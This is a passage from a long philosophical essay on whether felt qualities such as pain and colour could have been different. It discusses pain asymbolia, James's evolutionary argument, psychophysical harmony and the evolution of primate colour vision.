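A better test would change only what a person believes about the cause. A runner may enjoy an ache in the thigh after a race, but hate the same ache after a doctor suggests it could be a blood clot. But the ache might be no more unpleasant than before, only more worrying. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* makes this distinction in discussing *lobotomy*, an operation on the front of the brain that surgeons once used as a last resort for chronic pain. Patients often said afterwards that they still had the pain but that it no longer bothered them. They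 still reacted normally to pinpricks, so they may have still found pain unpleasant but stopped being anxious about it. This explanation fits the patients with asymbolia less well, because most of them hardly reacted even to a new pain.

### A silent alarm or one that nobody answers

Philosophers disagree about what patients with asymbolia have lost. Nikola Grahek, who brought the condition to philosophers' attention, thought that their pain keeps its sensory part but isn't unpleasant. Bain borrows a comparison to a security system that detects an intruder but sounds no alarm. This would explain why a patient doesn't wince at a pinprick, but not why he ignores the threat of a hammer or a lorry. People who have never been able to feel pain still try to avoid injury, so a person can see why they should avoid danger without feeling unpleasant pain.

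Colin Klein offers a broader explanation in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, where he argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On his *imperative* theory, a pain is a command from the body, such as an order to keep weight off a sprained ankle. Patients with asymbolia still receive the command but don't treat it as meant for them. Griffith and Kind repeat his comparison with a person who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise the officer is talking to him.

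Bain takes Klein to mean that the pain is still unpleasant. He asks why, in that case, the patients don't grimace and why they say the pain doesn't bother them. Not caring about their bodies might explain why they don't protect them, but people usually want an unpleasant feeling to stop simply because it is unpleasant.

Bain combines the two explanations. On his *evaluative* theory, an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged or in danger, and also represents this as bad. He compares such pain to fear. Two people may see a rock falling towards a vase, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid for it. Similarly, damage can't seem bad to someone who doesn't care about their body, so their pain is not unpleasant.

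| | Is a pinprick unpleasant to the patient? | Why doesn't the patient pull away? | Why does the patient ignore a hammer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grahek | No | The pain has lost its unpleasant part | Not explained |
| Klein | Yes, as Bain reads him | The patient doesn't care about the body | The patient doesn't care about the body |
| Bain | No | Damage doesn't seem bad, because the patient doesn't care about the body | The patient doesn't care about the body |

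Bain's theory explains the most, but thirst is a problem for it. Thirst is also an unpleasant feeling about the state of the body, yet at least one patient with asymbolia still drank when thirsty. Bain suggests that people may care separately about avoiding damage and about meeting the body's needs, and that the patients had lost only the first. That is possible, but he gives no independent evidence for it. He also presents his conclusions as conditional on asymbolia being as the clearest reports describe it.

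Some patients laughed, thanked the examiner or asked for more. Griffith and Kind mention the possibility that the command itself may have changed, from protecting the body to exposing it to harm. Jahn and Steinberg quote a similar suggestion from Schilder, that such patients might feel pain as ambivalent or even pleasurable. If he was right, the sensory part of pain has actually occurred with the opposite valence. But the evidence is mostly a few odd remarks and smiles from people with brain damage, many of whom also had trouble with language.

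### Could unpleasantness have been attractive?

Griffith and Kind argue that if pain must have both a sensory and an affective part, then a sensation without the affective part isn't pain. Duval and Klein answer that pain may typically have both parts without needing both, just as a person who has lost their kidneys is still human. For the question of arbitrariness, whether we call the patients' sensation pain matters less than whether it is the same sensation other people have as part of ordinary pain. The patients had felt ordinary pain for decades before their brain damage, so an articulate patient could have compared the two from memory, as the men in the hue-rotating goggles compared blue tomatoes with red ones.

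If the sensation is the same, the role link from felt quality to behaviour has two steps for pain. The sensation is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness makes the person try to stop it. Asymbolia and the hypnosis experiments suggest that the first step is contingent, since a similar sensation can be more unpleasant, less unpleasant or perhaps neutral. They don't show that the sensation could also be pleasant, but Zietsch's cheek is some evidence that it can.

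Even this would not show that the brain state of someone with an ordinary burn could have felt different. The hypnotised volunteers' brain activity changed along with their experience, and the patients with asymbolia had brain damage. An identity theorist would expect a different brain state to feel different.

The second step may be necessary even if the first is contingent. Bain holds that unpleasant pain always gives a person some motive to limit the damage, although a stronger motive can outweigh it, as when someone holds on to a hot dish to avoid dropping it on a child. On his theory, this is because unpleasant pain represents damage as bad, in the sense of something to avoid, and representing damage that way could not be what attracts a person to it. Bain rejects George Pitcher's theory that a pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, but that theory has a similar consequence,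 since it implies that nobody could find a pain unpleasant without wanting it to stop.

Even if unpleasantness is a further felt quality, and not an evaluation or a desire, one can still ask why it repels people and doesn't attract them. If Klein's patients find pain unpleasant but don't act on it, unpleasantness doesn't always repel people, but it doesn't attract these patients either. To show that unpleasantness can attract, we would need to find someone who sought out a feeling because it was unpleasant, with no other reward. Anna H. and Zietsch don't seem to be such cases, because she said that the pinpricks did her good, and he stops biting his cheek when he no longer likes the pain.

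## A creature that enjoys burns: natural selection and the match between pain and harm

Anna H.'s response to pinpricks was strange because harmful things nearly always hurt. William James observed in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that starvation, suffocation, wounds and burns are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. He knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they involved experiences that weren't vital or that not everyone shared.

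James reported an explanation from Herbert Spencer and others that natural selection had eliminated any animals that enjoyed what harmed them. An animal that enjoyed suffocating might keep its head under water and would then have "a longevity of four or five minutes". Descartes made the same argument from bodily welfare, but credited God instead of natural selection.

### James against epiphenomenalism

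James thought Spencer's explanation worked only if feelings affect what animals do. Many physiologists of the time believed they don't, a view now called epiphenomenalism. In 1874 T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which the engine produces but which does nothing to drive it. If pleasure and pain are like that, they can't affect whether an animal survives. James could then see no reason why burns should not give "thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony, while animals went on breathing and avoiding fire as before.

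Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows:

1. For the most part, useful things feel pleasant and harmful things feel unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects, natural selection can explain it.
4. So the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

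Zietsch gives a rough idea of how unlikely the match would be by chance. He lists 13 situations that would have affected our ancestors' survival or reproduction, such as touching something very hot, looking over a cliff edge, winning a contest and receiving a kindness. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the probability that all 13 would feel the way they should is

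(1/3)¹³ = 1/1,594,323

This assumes that the 13 feelings are independent. Suppose instead that the brain has one process for everything harmful and another for everything useful, and that each could have had any of the three valences. There would then be 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities, and the match would have a one in nine chance. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch claims only that a mismatch was more likely than not, which is enough to make a theory that predicts the match attractive.

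### Could pain be a by-product?

Useless features often evolve as by-products of useful ones, as men's nipples did. This undermines Karl Popper's 1978 argument that the mind could not have evolved if it were useless. Frank Jackson gave James the same reply, arguing that brain processes that protect the body may have evolved because they are useful, and that the feelings may have come with them as a by-product.

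Alexander Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, points out that James had ways of recognising by-products. James thought the paralysing fear of heights was one, because it varies greatly from person to person and does more harm than good. The pains that go with serious threats to the body differ in that almost everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and worse injuries generally hurt more. Particular needs also have their own feelings, such as thirst when the body lacks water.

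Biologists treat this kind of complexity and precision as a sign of selection, even in a feature whose function they don't know. Klein's example is the pecten, a complicated structure full of blood vessels inside a bird's eye. He concludes that selection probably shaped our pains too, which it could have done only if pains have effects.

However, a by-product can be as intricate as the thing that produces it. The shadow of a bird's wing follows the wing's outline exactly, although selection shaped only the wing. If more activity in some brain process always produced a stronger feeling, then selection for a precise process would have made the feelings precise too. But this doesn't explain why the feelings are unpleasant, since a creature that felt more pleasure the worse its injury would show the same precision.

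### Four kinds of creature

A more serious problem with step 3 is that selection can't explain the match by itself. Joseph Corabi defended James's argument in 2008 but had changed his mind by the time of *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014). Robinson and Mørch disagree with him about other things, but all three accept this point. To see why, imagine creatures that differ in how burns and food feel to them, and in what pain and pleasure make them do.

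| | Burns hurt and food is pleasant | Burns are pleasant and food hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Pain makes creatures avoid its cause, and pleasure makes them seek it | Avoids burns and eats, so it survives | Seeks burns and refuses food, so it dies out |
| Pain makes creatures seek its cause, and pleasure makes them avoid it | Seeks burns and refuses food, so it dies out | Avoids burns and eats, so it survives |

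If pain causes avoidance, natural selection favors creatures that feel pain when burned. If pain instead caused approach and pleasure caused avoidance, selection would favor creatures that feel pain when they eat and enjoy being burned. Those creatures would still run away from fire. Because both kinds behave identically, selection cannot favor one over the other.

Natural selection explains why burns hurt only if we already know what pain makes animals do. The contingency then lies in the link between a feeling and behaviour (the role link) rather than in the pairing of burns with pain. Genes can change how an animal's nerves connect, and so which stimuli set off which brain states. But if a law of nature makes pain repel, genes can't change that law, just as the evolution of wings didn't change how air pushes on them.

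In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett add that this is not a criticism of biology. A biologist who explains why injuries hurt can assume that pain leads to avoidance, because explaining the laws that connect minds with bodies isn't a biologist's job. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, an opinion article, makes the same point with imaginary "pain-pleasure inverts". They feel terrible pain when they eat and drink, but the pain makes them continue, so they would pass on their genes as well as we do.

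### What each theory of mind can predict

An identity theorist might reply that one of the rows is impossible. If pain *is* the brain process that makes animals withdraw from harm, no creature could have that process and feel pleasure instead.

Robinson accepts that such an identity, if true, would be necessary. But for all anyone could tell in advance, the process that makes animals withdraw might have turned out to be pleasure, so the bare claim that feelings are brain processes gives us no reason to expect burns to hurt. Mørch compares this claim to the theory that everything happens by necessity. We wouldn't say that each new event confirms that theory, because the theory didn't allow us to predict any of them.

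The identity theorist can say more specifically that pain is the process that causes withdrawal, which does predict the match between pain and harm. But an epiphenomenalist can be just as specific and say that, by a law of nature, this process produces pain as a side effect. Mørch thinks neither version explains much, since each assumes the facts it was supposed to explain. The identity theorist still has one advantage, because identities arguably need no explanation, while a law connecting two different things seems to need one.

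Interactionist dualists believe that non-physical feelings affect the brain, so they expect pain to have some effect, but their theory doesn't imply that the effect will be avoidance. They too need a specific law connecting pain with avoidance, and James's argument then gives no reason to prefer their law to the epiphenomenalist's. Robinson nevertheless thinks that, because of James, epiphenomenalists have to either explain the match between pain and harm in some other way or show that their rivals can't explain it.

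*Panpsychism* is the view that even the basic parts of matter have experiences. In one popular version, physics describes only what particles do, and experience is what they are like in themselves. This may help explain how feelings can affect bodies without interfering with physics. According to Zietsch, it doesn't help explain the match between pain and harm. Even if an electron has some very simple experience, we can't infer that the experiences in an injured person's brain will combine into pain rather than the look of green.

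### Maya steps on a nail

Mørch's own solution, which she calls the *phenomenal powers* view, is that pain makes creatures try to avoid it *because of how it feels*. On this view, any feeling with the same character would have to make whoever had it try to avoid it, unless another motive or cause interfered. The creatures in the second row of the table would then be impossible, and natural selection could explain why pain matches harm, as James thought.

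Mørch supports this with a story about a girl called Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has grown up in isolation, so she doesn't know that pain makes people avoid things. After she is cured, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once, from this single experience, that the feeling will make her and anyone else who has it try to avoid it. We can't predict the effects of most causes this way. Someone who knew only how a heavy object looks and feels could not predict how fast it would fall.

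If Mørch is right, she can explain the match between pain and harm without a separate law for each feeling. Her one principle is that feelings have their effects because of what they are like, and everyone who has felt pain or pleasure already knows what those feelings are like. In her draft paper *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch also argues that this view best explains why feelings and behaviour fit together so fortunately.

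Zietsch doubts that the story shows this. A nail through the foot is alarming in itself, so readers may be reacting to the injury. Even without the nail, they can imagine Maya's pain only by recalling their own, and they have associated pain with injury since before they can remember. Mørch replies that an association can make something hard to believe but doesn't usually make it inconceivable. People can also easily imagine pain leading to approach if something other than its felt quality is responsible. They shouldn't be able to do this if habit had fused the two ideas. The reply is fair, but it still relies on what people find they can imagine.

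Masochism and asymbolia are obvious problem cases for Mørch's theory. She says that masochists seek an accompanying pleasure, a claim Zietsch disputes by describing how he bites his cheek. She deals with asymbolia by limiting her theory to pain that feels the way it normally does, including its unpleasantness, which makes counterexamples harder to find. She insists that this restriction doesn't make the theory true by definition, because she identifies normal pain by how it feels and not by what it makes people do.

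Cutter and Crummett raise a harder problem. Mørch's examples concern what pain makes people *try* to do, which isn't the same as how they move. They see nothing incoherent in pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world, though it may be hard to imagine pain that doesn't make a person try to escape it.

Mørch suggests that selection might favour creatures whose attempts succeed. But the table applies to attempts as well. Suppose that trying to reach something moved the body away from it, and trying to escape moved the body closer. A creature that enjoyed burns would try to reach the fire, and its body would retreat. It would survive, because selection favours bodies that avoid harm, whatever their owners are trying to do. Mørch also suggests taking it as given that attempts usually succeed, and notes that no rival theory explains this either. That is reasonable, but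 it leaves part of the role link unexplained.

### Learning to dislike pain

Zietsch thinks each person learns to find pain unpleasant, and that natural selection didn't attach the unpleasantness to it. In his theory, which he calls *sensational associative learning*, the sensation that accompanies an injury is neutral at first. It keeps occurring together with bodily harm, so the brain comes to interpret the sensation itself as bad, starting very early in development and perhaps before birth. Zietsch compares this to an animal learning to avoid a red light that it repeatedly sees just before an electric shock.

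This would explain why some feelings can be either pleasant or unpleasant. Nervous fluttering is unpleasant before a speech one hasn't prepared and pleasant before a date. Zietsch says this is because the feeling accompanies both threats and rewards.

The animal in the experiment already dislikes the shock, which seems to be why it learns to avoid the light. If nothing is unpleasant at first, it is unclear how the learning could begin. Zietsch answers that natural selection has given animals a built-in list of things to avoid, which they can act on without feeling anything. Even honeybees avoid certain things by instinct and learn to avoid whatever goes with them. He adds that pain couldn't supply the list, because the body has to register that something is harmful before it can produce pain.

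That seems right, so learning can start without felt valence. The mice that had never tasted anything bitter still stopped drinking when a laser stimulated the bitter area of their brains. Their avoidance didn't depend on learning, which fits this answer but also fits the view that bitterness is unpleasant from the start. A real Maya could help decide between the two. If Zietsch is right, her first pain should seem strange but not unpleasant, at least until she has connected it with the injury. One experience might be enough for that, so she would have to describe the feeling quickly.

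A deeper problem is why a sensation that the brain interprets as bad should *feel* bad. Zietsch says the interpreting isn't conscious, and that a person can interpret a virus as bad without feeling anything unpleasant. He also says that when we call our own sensation unpleasant, we mean that we interpret it as bad. If unpleasantness is an extra quality that the interpretation produces, the interpretation could have produced a pleasant quality instead, and both rows of the table are possible again. If unpleasantness is just the interpretation, the problem disappears, but only because Zietsch has defined unpleasantness by what it does, much as a functionalist would.

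His theory also leaves the rest of the felt quality arbitrary. He allows that the same stimulus might naturally produce different sensations in different people. On this view, a burn could have produced the sensation we get from grass, and the victim would have learned to hate that sensation.

### Is there anything to match?

Two other replies make the match true by definition. Robinson offered one in 2023 on behalf of epiphenomenalists, as Zietsch reports. Robinson suggests that in any possible world, "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling results from the brain events that lead a creature to continue or repeat what it is doing. Whatever the inverts feel when they eat is therefore pleasure, and there can't be a world in which pleasure goes with the wrong things.

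But this settles only what to call the feeling. If eating gave the inverts the feeling that burns give us, they might be right to call it "pleasure" in their language, but we could still ask why eating doesn't feel that way to us. Zietsch rejects the proposal because he identifies sensations by how they feel, not by the behaviour that goes with them.

*Analytic functionalists* make the stronger claim that "pain" means a state that damage usually causes and that usually leads to avoidance. On this view, there is no further feeling that could be reversed in the inverts. A creature that screams, runs from fire and dreads the next burn is in pain, and it would be a contradiction to say that it is secretly delighted.

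Mørch accepts that this would remove the puzzle, but she objects that if the connection were part of the meaning of "pain", people who understand the word shouldn't find the match puzzling. She admits that her argument assumes analytic functionalism is false and gives no new reason to reject it. Cutter and Crummett offer a reason by asking us to imagine a bodiless mind whose experience is exactly like that of a person under torture. This experience has no connection with injury or movement, yet it still seems terrible.

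Many people, however, find the idea of the inverts absurd, far more so than the idea of someone seeing red where others see green. The Scientific American article grants that the inverts seem nonsensical, but says they can be ruled out only by giving up the sharp division between feeling and behaviour that makes them conceivable. Their apparent absurdity counts in favour of both functionalism and Mørch's theory, which also implies that they are impossible.

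### From harmony to God

Cutter and Crummett use the match between pain and avoidance as evidence for God. They call the fit between felt qualities and their causes and effects *psychophysical harmony*, and it extends beyond pleasure and pain. For example, the brain state that makes a person reach for a ball comes with an experience of something round, rather than of a triangle or random static. People's descriptions of their experiences also tend to be true, as when they say that orange looks more like red than like green.

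They argue that even if the brain causes both the experience and the description, this doesn't explain why the description is true of the experience. They compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always makes a crunching noise before it prints "HIGH", and a shared mechanism would be enough to explain that. The other makes a high-pitched sound before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD". A shared mechanism would explain why these words and sounds occur together, but not why the words correctly describe the sounds.

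Their argument compares how likely harmony would be with and without God. A good God would have a reason to create beings whose feelings make sense of what they do. If nothing designed the laws, most of the possible laws would produce a mismatch, and one of the simplest would give every physical state the same experience of a buzzing noise. The comparison changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(harmony, if God exists) / P(harmony, if not)

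In their example, someone begins by thinking God's existence is a tenth as likely as the alternative. If harmony is 50 times as likely with God as without, the odds become 1/10 × 50 = 5, so God's existence is five times as likely as the alternative.

*A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) rejects the argument and describes how quickly it spread among religious apologists online. Philosophers have since extended the puzzle. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why the laws linking matter with experience apply to anything in the universe. For example, a law that gave pain only to a kind of brain that never existed would produce no pain.

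Mørch agrees with Cutter and Crummett that one familiar reply to arguments from design doesn't work here. The reply is that there may be very many universes with different laws, and it's no surprise that ours allows observers because we couldn't find ourselves in one that didn't. In their view, this fails because inverts would be observers too, alive and conscious even though eating would make them miserable.

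### How much depends on functionalism

Cutter and Crummett say that their argument works even for people who think functionalism is probably true. They mean the kind of functionalism on which scientists have to discover which functional state pain is. Before that discovery, many answers would have been possible, and few of them would have been harmonious. On this view, even God couldn't have changed the answer, but someone who leaves some room for dualism should still take harmony as evidence that God chose the laws.

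Analytic functionalism is different because it makes harmony certain whether or not God exists. Cutter and Crummett assume that it is false. The invented numbers below show how much that assumption matters. They are based on two further assumptions: without functionalism, harmony has a probability of 0.5 if God chose the laws and 0.001 if nobody did, and a person's confidence in functionalism doesn't depend on whether God exists.

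| What the person believes about the mind | P(harmony, if God exists) | P(harmony, if not) | How many times as likely with God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism is certain | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 90% functionalism that needs discovery, 10% dualism | 0.0509 | 0.001 | About 51 |
| 10% analytic functionalism, 90% dualism | 0.55 | 0.1009 | About 5.5 |

The second row supports Cutter and Crummett, since someone who is 90% sure of the first kind of functionalism still has strong evidence for God. In the third row, only 10% confidence in analytic functionalism removes most of the effect. Harmony then has a probability of at least 0.1 without God, so God's existence can't make it more than ten times as likely, however improbable harmony is on other theories. The argument is therefore strong only if we are almost certain that pain isn't, by definition, what makes creatures avoid harm.

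### Other naturalist replies

Naturalists who aren't functionalists could accept Mørch's theory, or they could suppose that the laws of nature favour harmony. Bradford Saad has proposed a basic law by which an experience tends to cause the response it gives a person most reason to make. The Scientific American article also suggests laws that work towards a goal, such as making consciousness and behaviour match. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to Saad's law, but they point out that most naturalists don't believe in a universe with built-in goals. Saad's proposal also leaves open why such a law would exist.

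Critics can ask the same question about God. If God wants good things and acts to bring them about, then God's mind is harmonious too, and nobody arranged that. A theist may reply that God's nature is necessary, but a naturalist can say the same about the connection between pain and avoidance. Each side then has to show why its claim of necessity is more believable.

Suffering is a further difficulty. Cutter and Crummett accept that it may count against God's existence, but think harmony could be strong enough evidence to outweigh it. But they first present their argument assuming that physical causes fully explain what the body does. If so, God could have given burn victims a mild or even pleasant feeling, and they would still have pulled away from the fire and nursed their wounds. A good God would have to think it better for them to be in agony so that their feelings fit their behavior.

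## Ripe fruit and flushed skin: has selection chosen how colours look?

The pain of a burn seems to be a reason to move away from the fire. The look of red doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to do anything, but people explain it by evolution too. They say red looks the way it does because that look helped our ancestors find ripe fruit among leaves, or notice that another animal was angry or ready to mate.

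Natural selection can shape colour vision only through differences that affect survival or reproduction. Genes can produce such differences by changing at least four traits: the pigments in the cones, how well an animal tells one light from another, how strongly a colour draws its attention, and what the animal is born inclined to do or feel when it sees that colour. *Gaze Duration Biases for Colours in Combination with Dissonant and Consonant Sounds*, a study of orangutans, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's remark that signal colours usually catch attention, carry information and directly affect the viewer's emotions. There is evidence that selection has shaped some of these four traits, but whether it has thereby shaped how red looks is a separate question.

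### A third cone

Primates descend from mammals with two types of cone. Humans, apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia have three, and the extra one lets them tell reds from greens. In many monkey species of Central and South America, only some females have three. The gene for the M or L pigment lies on the X chromosome and comes in several versions, so a female can inherit two different ones, while a male has only one.

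Our three cone types are unevenly spaced, with the M and L sensitivity peaks close together and the S peak at a much shorter wavelength. Bees and many birds and reptiles have more evenly spaced receptors. *Experimental evidence that primate trichromacy is well suited for detecting primate social colour signals* (Hiramatsu, Melin and colleagues, 2017) describes several explanations. The spacing may be left over from the common origin of the M and L pigments. It may also keep vision sharp, because the eye adds the M and L signals to judge lightness, and a lens can't focus very different wavelengths at the same distance. Or selection may have favoured it because closely spaced cones are good at separating similar reds and greens, which would help an animal find ripe fruit and young leaves or notice changes in skin colour.

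American monkeys offer a good test of the fruit hypothesis because animals with two cone types and animals with three live in the same group and feed in the same trees. Melin and colleagues followed 72 white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica for 14 months (*Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins*, 2017). They recorded 19,043 instances of a monkey eating fruit, in 1,602 feeding bouts on 27 plant species. After allowing for plant species and age, they found that monkeys with three cone types ate conspicuously coloured fruit faster than the others did.

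Earlier field studies had mostly failed to find such an advantage, although captive monkeys with three cone types were better at finding red and orange targets than those with two. Monkeys with two types seem to partly compensate for what they miss. Kawamura (2016), in *Color vision diversity and significance in primates inferred from genetic and field studies*, reports that these monkeys sniffed more figs and took longer over them than monkeys with three types, but fed at the same rate. Melin, Nevo and colleagues, in *Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies in wild capuchin monkeys*, studied 75 capuchins over 25 months and also found that those with two cone types sniffed fruit more often.

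Eating faster matters to selection only if it leads to more surviving young. According to *Group benefit associated with polymorphic trichromacy in a Malagasy primate*, long-term records of capuchins show no difference in reproductive success between the two kinds of monkey. The benefit may be too small to detect, or other benefits may cancel it out. Monkeys with two cone types are better at finding camouflaged food, which could explain why both kinds persist.

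### Reading a monkey's face

In *Bare skin, blood and the evolution of primate colour vision*, Changizi, Zhang and Shimojo (2006) proposed another use for the third cone. They calculated that the M and L cones of primates like us are close to the best possible pair for detecting how much oxygen the blood under the skin carries. An animal that could see this might learn whether another was angry, frightened or ready to mate.

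Hiramatsu and colleagues tested part of this idea using photographs of female rhesus macaques, whose faces become redder and darker around the time they are fertile. They showed 60 people with normal colour vision pairs of images of the same monkey, one from when she was seeking a mate and one from when she wasn't, and asked them to pick the image in which she was seeking a mate. The researchers altered the pictures to imitate how six kinds of eye would see them, and assigned ten people to each kind.

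| Simulated eye | Cone peaks (nanometres) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human or macaque | 420, 530, 560 | Highest |
| M and L cones closer together, as in many American monkeys | 420, 545, 560 | Highest |
| No S cones | 530, 560 | Intermediate |
| Three evenly spaced cones | 420, 490, 560 | Lower |
| No M cones | 420, 560 | Lower |
| No L cones | 420, 530 | Lower |

People with a simulated eye that had only M and L cones did better than people with three evenly spaced types, so the spacing mattered more than the number. The researchers measured redness by comparing the two signals:

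redness = (L − M) / (L + M)

For example, suppose a pale face gives an L signal of 0.50 and an M signal of 0.40. Its redness is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. If the face flushes and the signals fall to 0.48 and 0.34, redness rises to 0.14/0.82, or about 0.17. An eye detects this change best if its M signal falls noticeably more than its L signal.

The experiment shows that our cones suit the task, but not that they evolved for it. Hiramatsu and colleagues point out that the third cone may first have helped primates feed, and that faces may then have evolved colours that existing eyes could see. The viewers were people comparing two pictures side by side in steady light, which is easier than remembering a face in a forest.

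Comparisons between species give the idea less support. Changizi has argued that primates with three-cone vision tend to have bare faces. The University of Bristol's *Colourful primates don’t have better colour vision, study finds* describes a study that classified primates by whether they had red skin or reddish fur, and found that species with better colour vision were no more likely to have either. This counts against the idea that good colour vision encouraged colourful signals. It doesn't refute Changizi's argument, because a bare face that isn't normally red can still flush.

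Some evidence concerns how colours look, not just how well people tell them apart. *Paradoxical impact of memory on color appearance of faces* reports that an object's apparent colour depended on whether it was shaped like a face, and that the brain gives more weight to colour signals from faces than from other objects, including ripe fruit. Selection could have produced this bias, but the bias affects which familiar colour a face appears to have and doesn't explain why that colour looks the way it does.

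### Apples, rubies and the sky

Imagine a capuchin with three cone types whose felt qualities of red and green have been swapped since birth. Its cones, nerve signals and appetite for ripe figs are the same as in other capuchins. Ripe figs look to it the way leaves look to the others, but they stand out just as clearly, and it eats them just as fast. If such an animal is possible, selection for finding fruit couldn't have favoured the ordinary look of red over this one. As with pain, selection can favour a feeling only if the feeling, or the brain state that goes with it, already has a particular effect.

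Dennett would deny that the animal is possible, and his account of how colours evolved is meant to make us less tempted to imagine it. In the chapter of *Consciousness Explained* comparing human colour judgments with a robot's, he argues that colours and colour vision "were made for each other". Insects' eyes evolved together with the flowers that insects pollinate. Apples turn red because animals that could see ripe ones ate them and spread their seeds, and those animals' eyes improved because there were ripe apples to find. Animals that could tell red berries from green ones could also tell rubies from emeralds, though they had no need to. Likewise, Dennett says that the sky is blue "because apples are red and grapes are purple, not the other way around".

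Colour vision probably evolved before colourful fruits and flowers. In ISCC's *How life became colorful*, a talk abstract, the biologist John Wiens estimates that colour vision began 400 to 500 million years ago, colourful fruits about 300 million years ago and colourful flowers about 200 million years ago. The first animals to see colours must have used them for something else. Fruits and flowers could still have adapted to the eyes of the animals around them, and later eyes to the fruits, so Dennett's account may be right about particular species even if it is wrong about how colour vision started.

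Dennett's account explains why things with little in common physically can share a colour. A butterfly's wing and a cobalt pigment can be the same blue, although they reflect light for different reasons, because an eye that evolved for other purposes groups them together. The account also explains why colours aren't emotionally neutral. Dennett thinks people inherit likes and dislikes that once helped their ancestors, along with others that never had any use. He cites Humphrey's finding that rhesus monkeys prefer blue-green light and become agitated in red light, possibly because light is red at dawn and dusk, when most of their predators hunt.

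Otto, the imaginary critic in Dennett's book, complains that none of this explains why pink should look like *this*. Dennett replies, as he does with the torn Jell-O box, that Otto is only pointing to his own detector. That reply also answers the case of the capuchin, if we accept it. Without it, the history of apples and eyes still explains which lights look alike and why some of them please or alarm us, but not why pink looks the way it does.

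### Why clocks turn clockwise

Humphrey (2000), in *The Privatization of Sensation*, proposes that selection could have shaped the quality of sensations before they became private. He thinks this avoids an apparent dilemma. Selection can shape only what makes a public difference, and the quality of a sensation seems to make none, so it seems that either selection didn't shape the quality or the quality isn't really private.

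Humphrey distinguishes sensation, which tells an animal what is happening to it, from perception, which tells it what is out in the world. Perception relies on memory and guesswork, so it can drift from the facts. On his account, sensation keeps perception tied to the present. But any quality could do this, and Humphrey accepts that a green sensation could mark the arrival of red light as well as a red one does today.

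Humphrey's explanation for why we have the red one is historical, and he illustrates it with clocks. In the northern hemisphere, a sundial's shadow moves in the direction we now call clockwise. The makers of mechanical clocks could have chosen either direction, but they followed the shadow because people were used to reading the time that way. Someone who studied only the inside of a modern clock would find no good reason for the direction. Humphrey also gives the example of our blood, which has roughly the salt composition of seawater because our fish ancestors needed it to. By the time animals moved onto land, the rest of the body had adapted to it.

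He admits that his history of sensation is a cartoon. It has five stages:

1. A simple sea animal responds to whatever touches its surface. It wriggles in one way when it meets salt and in another when red light falls on it. Selection favours the wriggle that suits each stimulus.
2. It becomes useful for the animal to keep track of what is happening to it. The commands that produce a wriggle already contain the details of where the stimulus is, what kind it is and how to deal with it, so the animal monitors its own commands.
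3. The animal's way of life changes and the wriggles stop being useful. It still depends on the commands for information, so it can't stop issuing them.
4. The commands no longer reach the surface of the body. They stop at points further and further in along the incoming nerve, until they form a closed loop inside the brain.
5. Selection no longer affects the form of the response, since nothing outside the brain depends on it. The form stays much as it was, though it may drift a little.

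On this theory, seeing red is something a person does. Humphrey says that we respond "redly" to light at the eye, in a style we inherited from animals that needed it. If he is right, red light could have come to look different, and changing its look today would have no practical effect, but there would still be an explanation for why it looks red.

The explanation works well for clocks because the hands and the shadow share the feature that needs explaining. Both turn in the same direction, and anyone could see the shadow turn. The sea animal passed on a pattern of commands for a wriggle. Humphrey says there is no reason to think the animal was aware of anything at first, so it had no look of red to pass on. That look has to arise at the second stage, when the animal begins to monitor its commands. But why should monitoring the command to wriggle in one way look red, rather than green or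 like nothing at all? Two animals with the same wriggle and the same commands would do equally well whatever the monitoring felt like, so selection on the wriggle can't have determined how it felt.

Humphrey could say that the sensation is the activity of issuing and monitoring the command. Like Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, he denies that a sensation is an object we inspect. But Reid equated feeling a pain with being pained, and Humphrey prefers the word "paining" because he thinks sensing is active, not passive. Identifying the sensation with the activity would make him a kind of functionalist or identity theorist. The animal's history would then explain why our brains have this activity and not another, but the claim that the activity looks red would still depend on the identity. He also thinks that the later loop in the brain gives sensations their special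 feel by stretching them out in time. If so, the loop might help explain why sensations feel like anything, but every sense has such a loop, so it can't explain the difference between red and green.

The evolution of colour vision raises another difficulty. If primates with three cone types descend from mammals with two, our ancestors went through a long period when they could hardly have told red light from green by its hue, so they would have had little use for separate responses to the two. Perhaps the old commands survived unused and the new cone signals somehow reached them, but we would still need to explain why signals from the L cones reached the command for red. Olo raises a similar doubt, since it looked close to familiar blue-greens although no ancestor had ever responded to M cones firing alone. A colour's look seems more likely to depend on general rules for combining signals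 than to descend from its own ancient response.

### Is a colour the sum of its links?

Changizi tries to explain how colours look by what they do now. In HuffPost's *Understanding Color Perception*, he responds to the biologist Richard Dawkins's suggestion that colours are internal labels that another species could use for something else, so that a bat might hear a furry moth as red and a leathery locust as blue. Changizi replies that people find swapped colours easy to imagine only because they have not known what colours are for. Hardly anyone, he argues, imagines a person who hears loudness as pitch and pitch as loudness, or who sees up as down, because those qualities are obviously connected to everything else we perceive.

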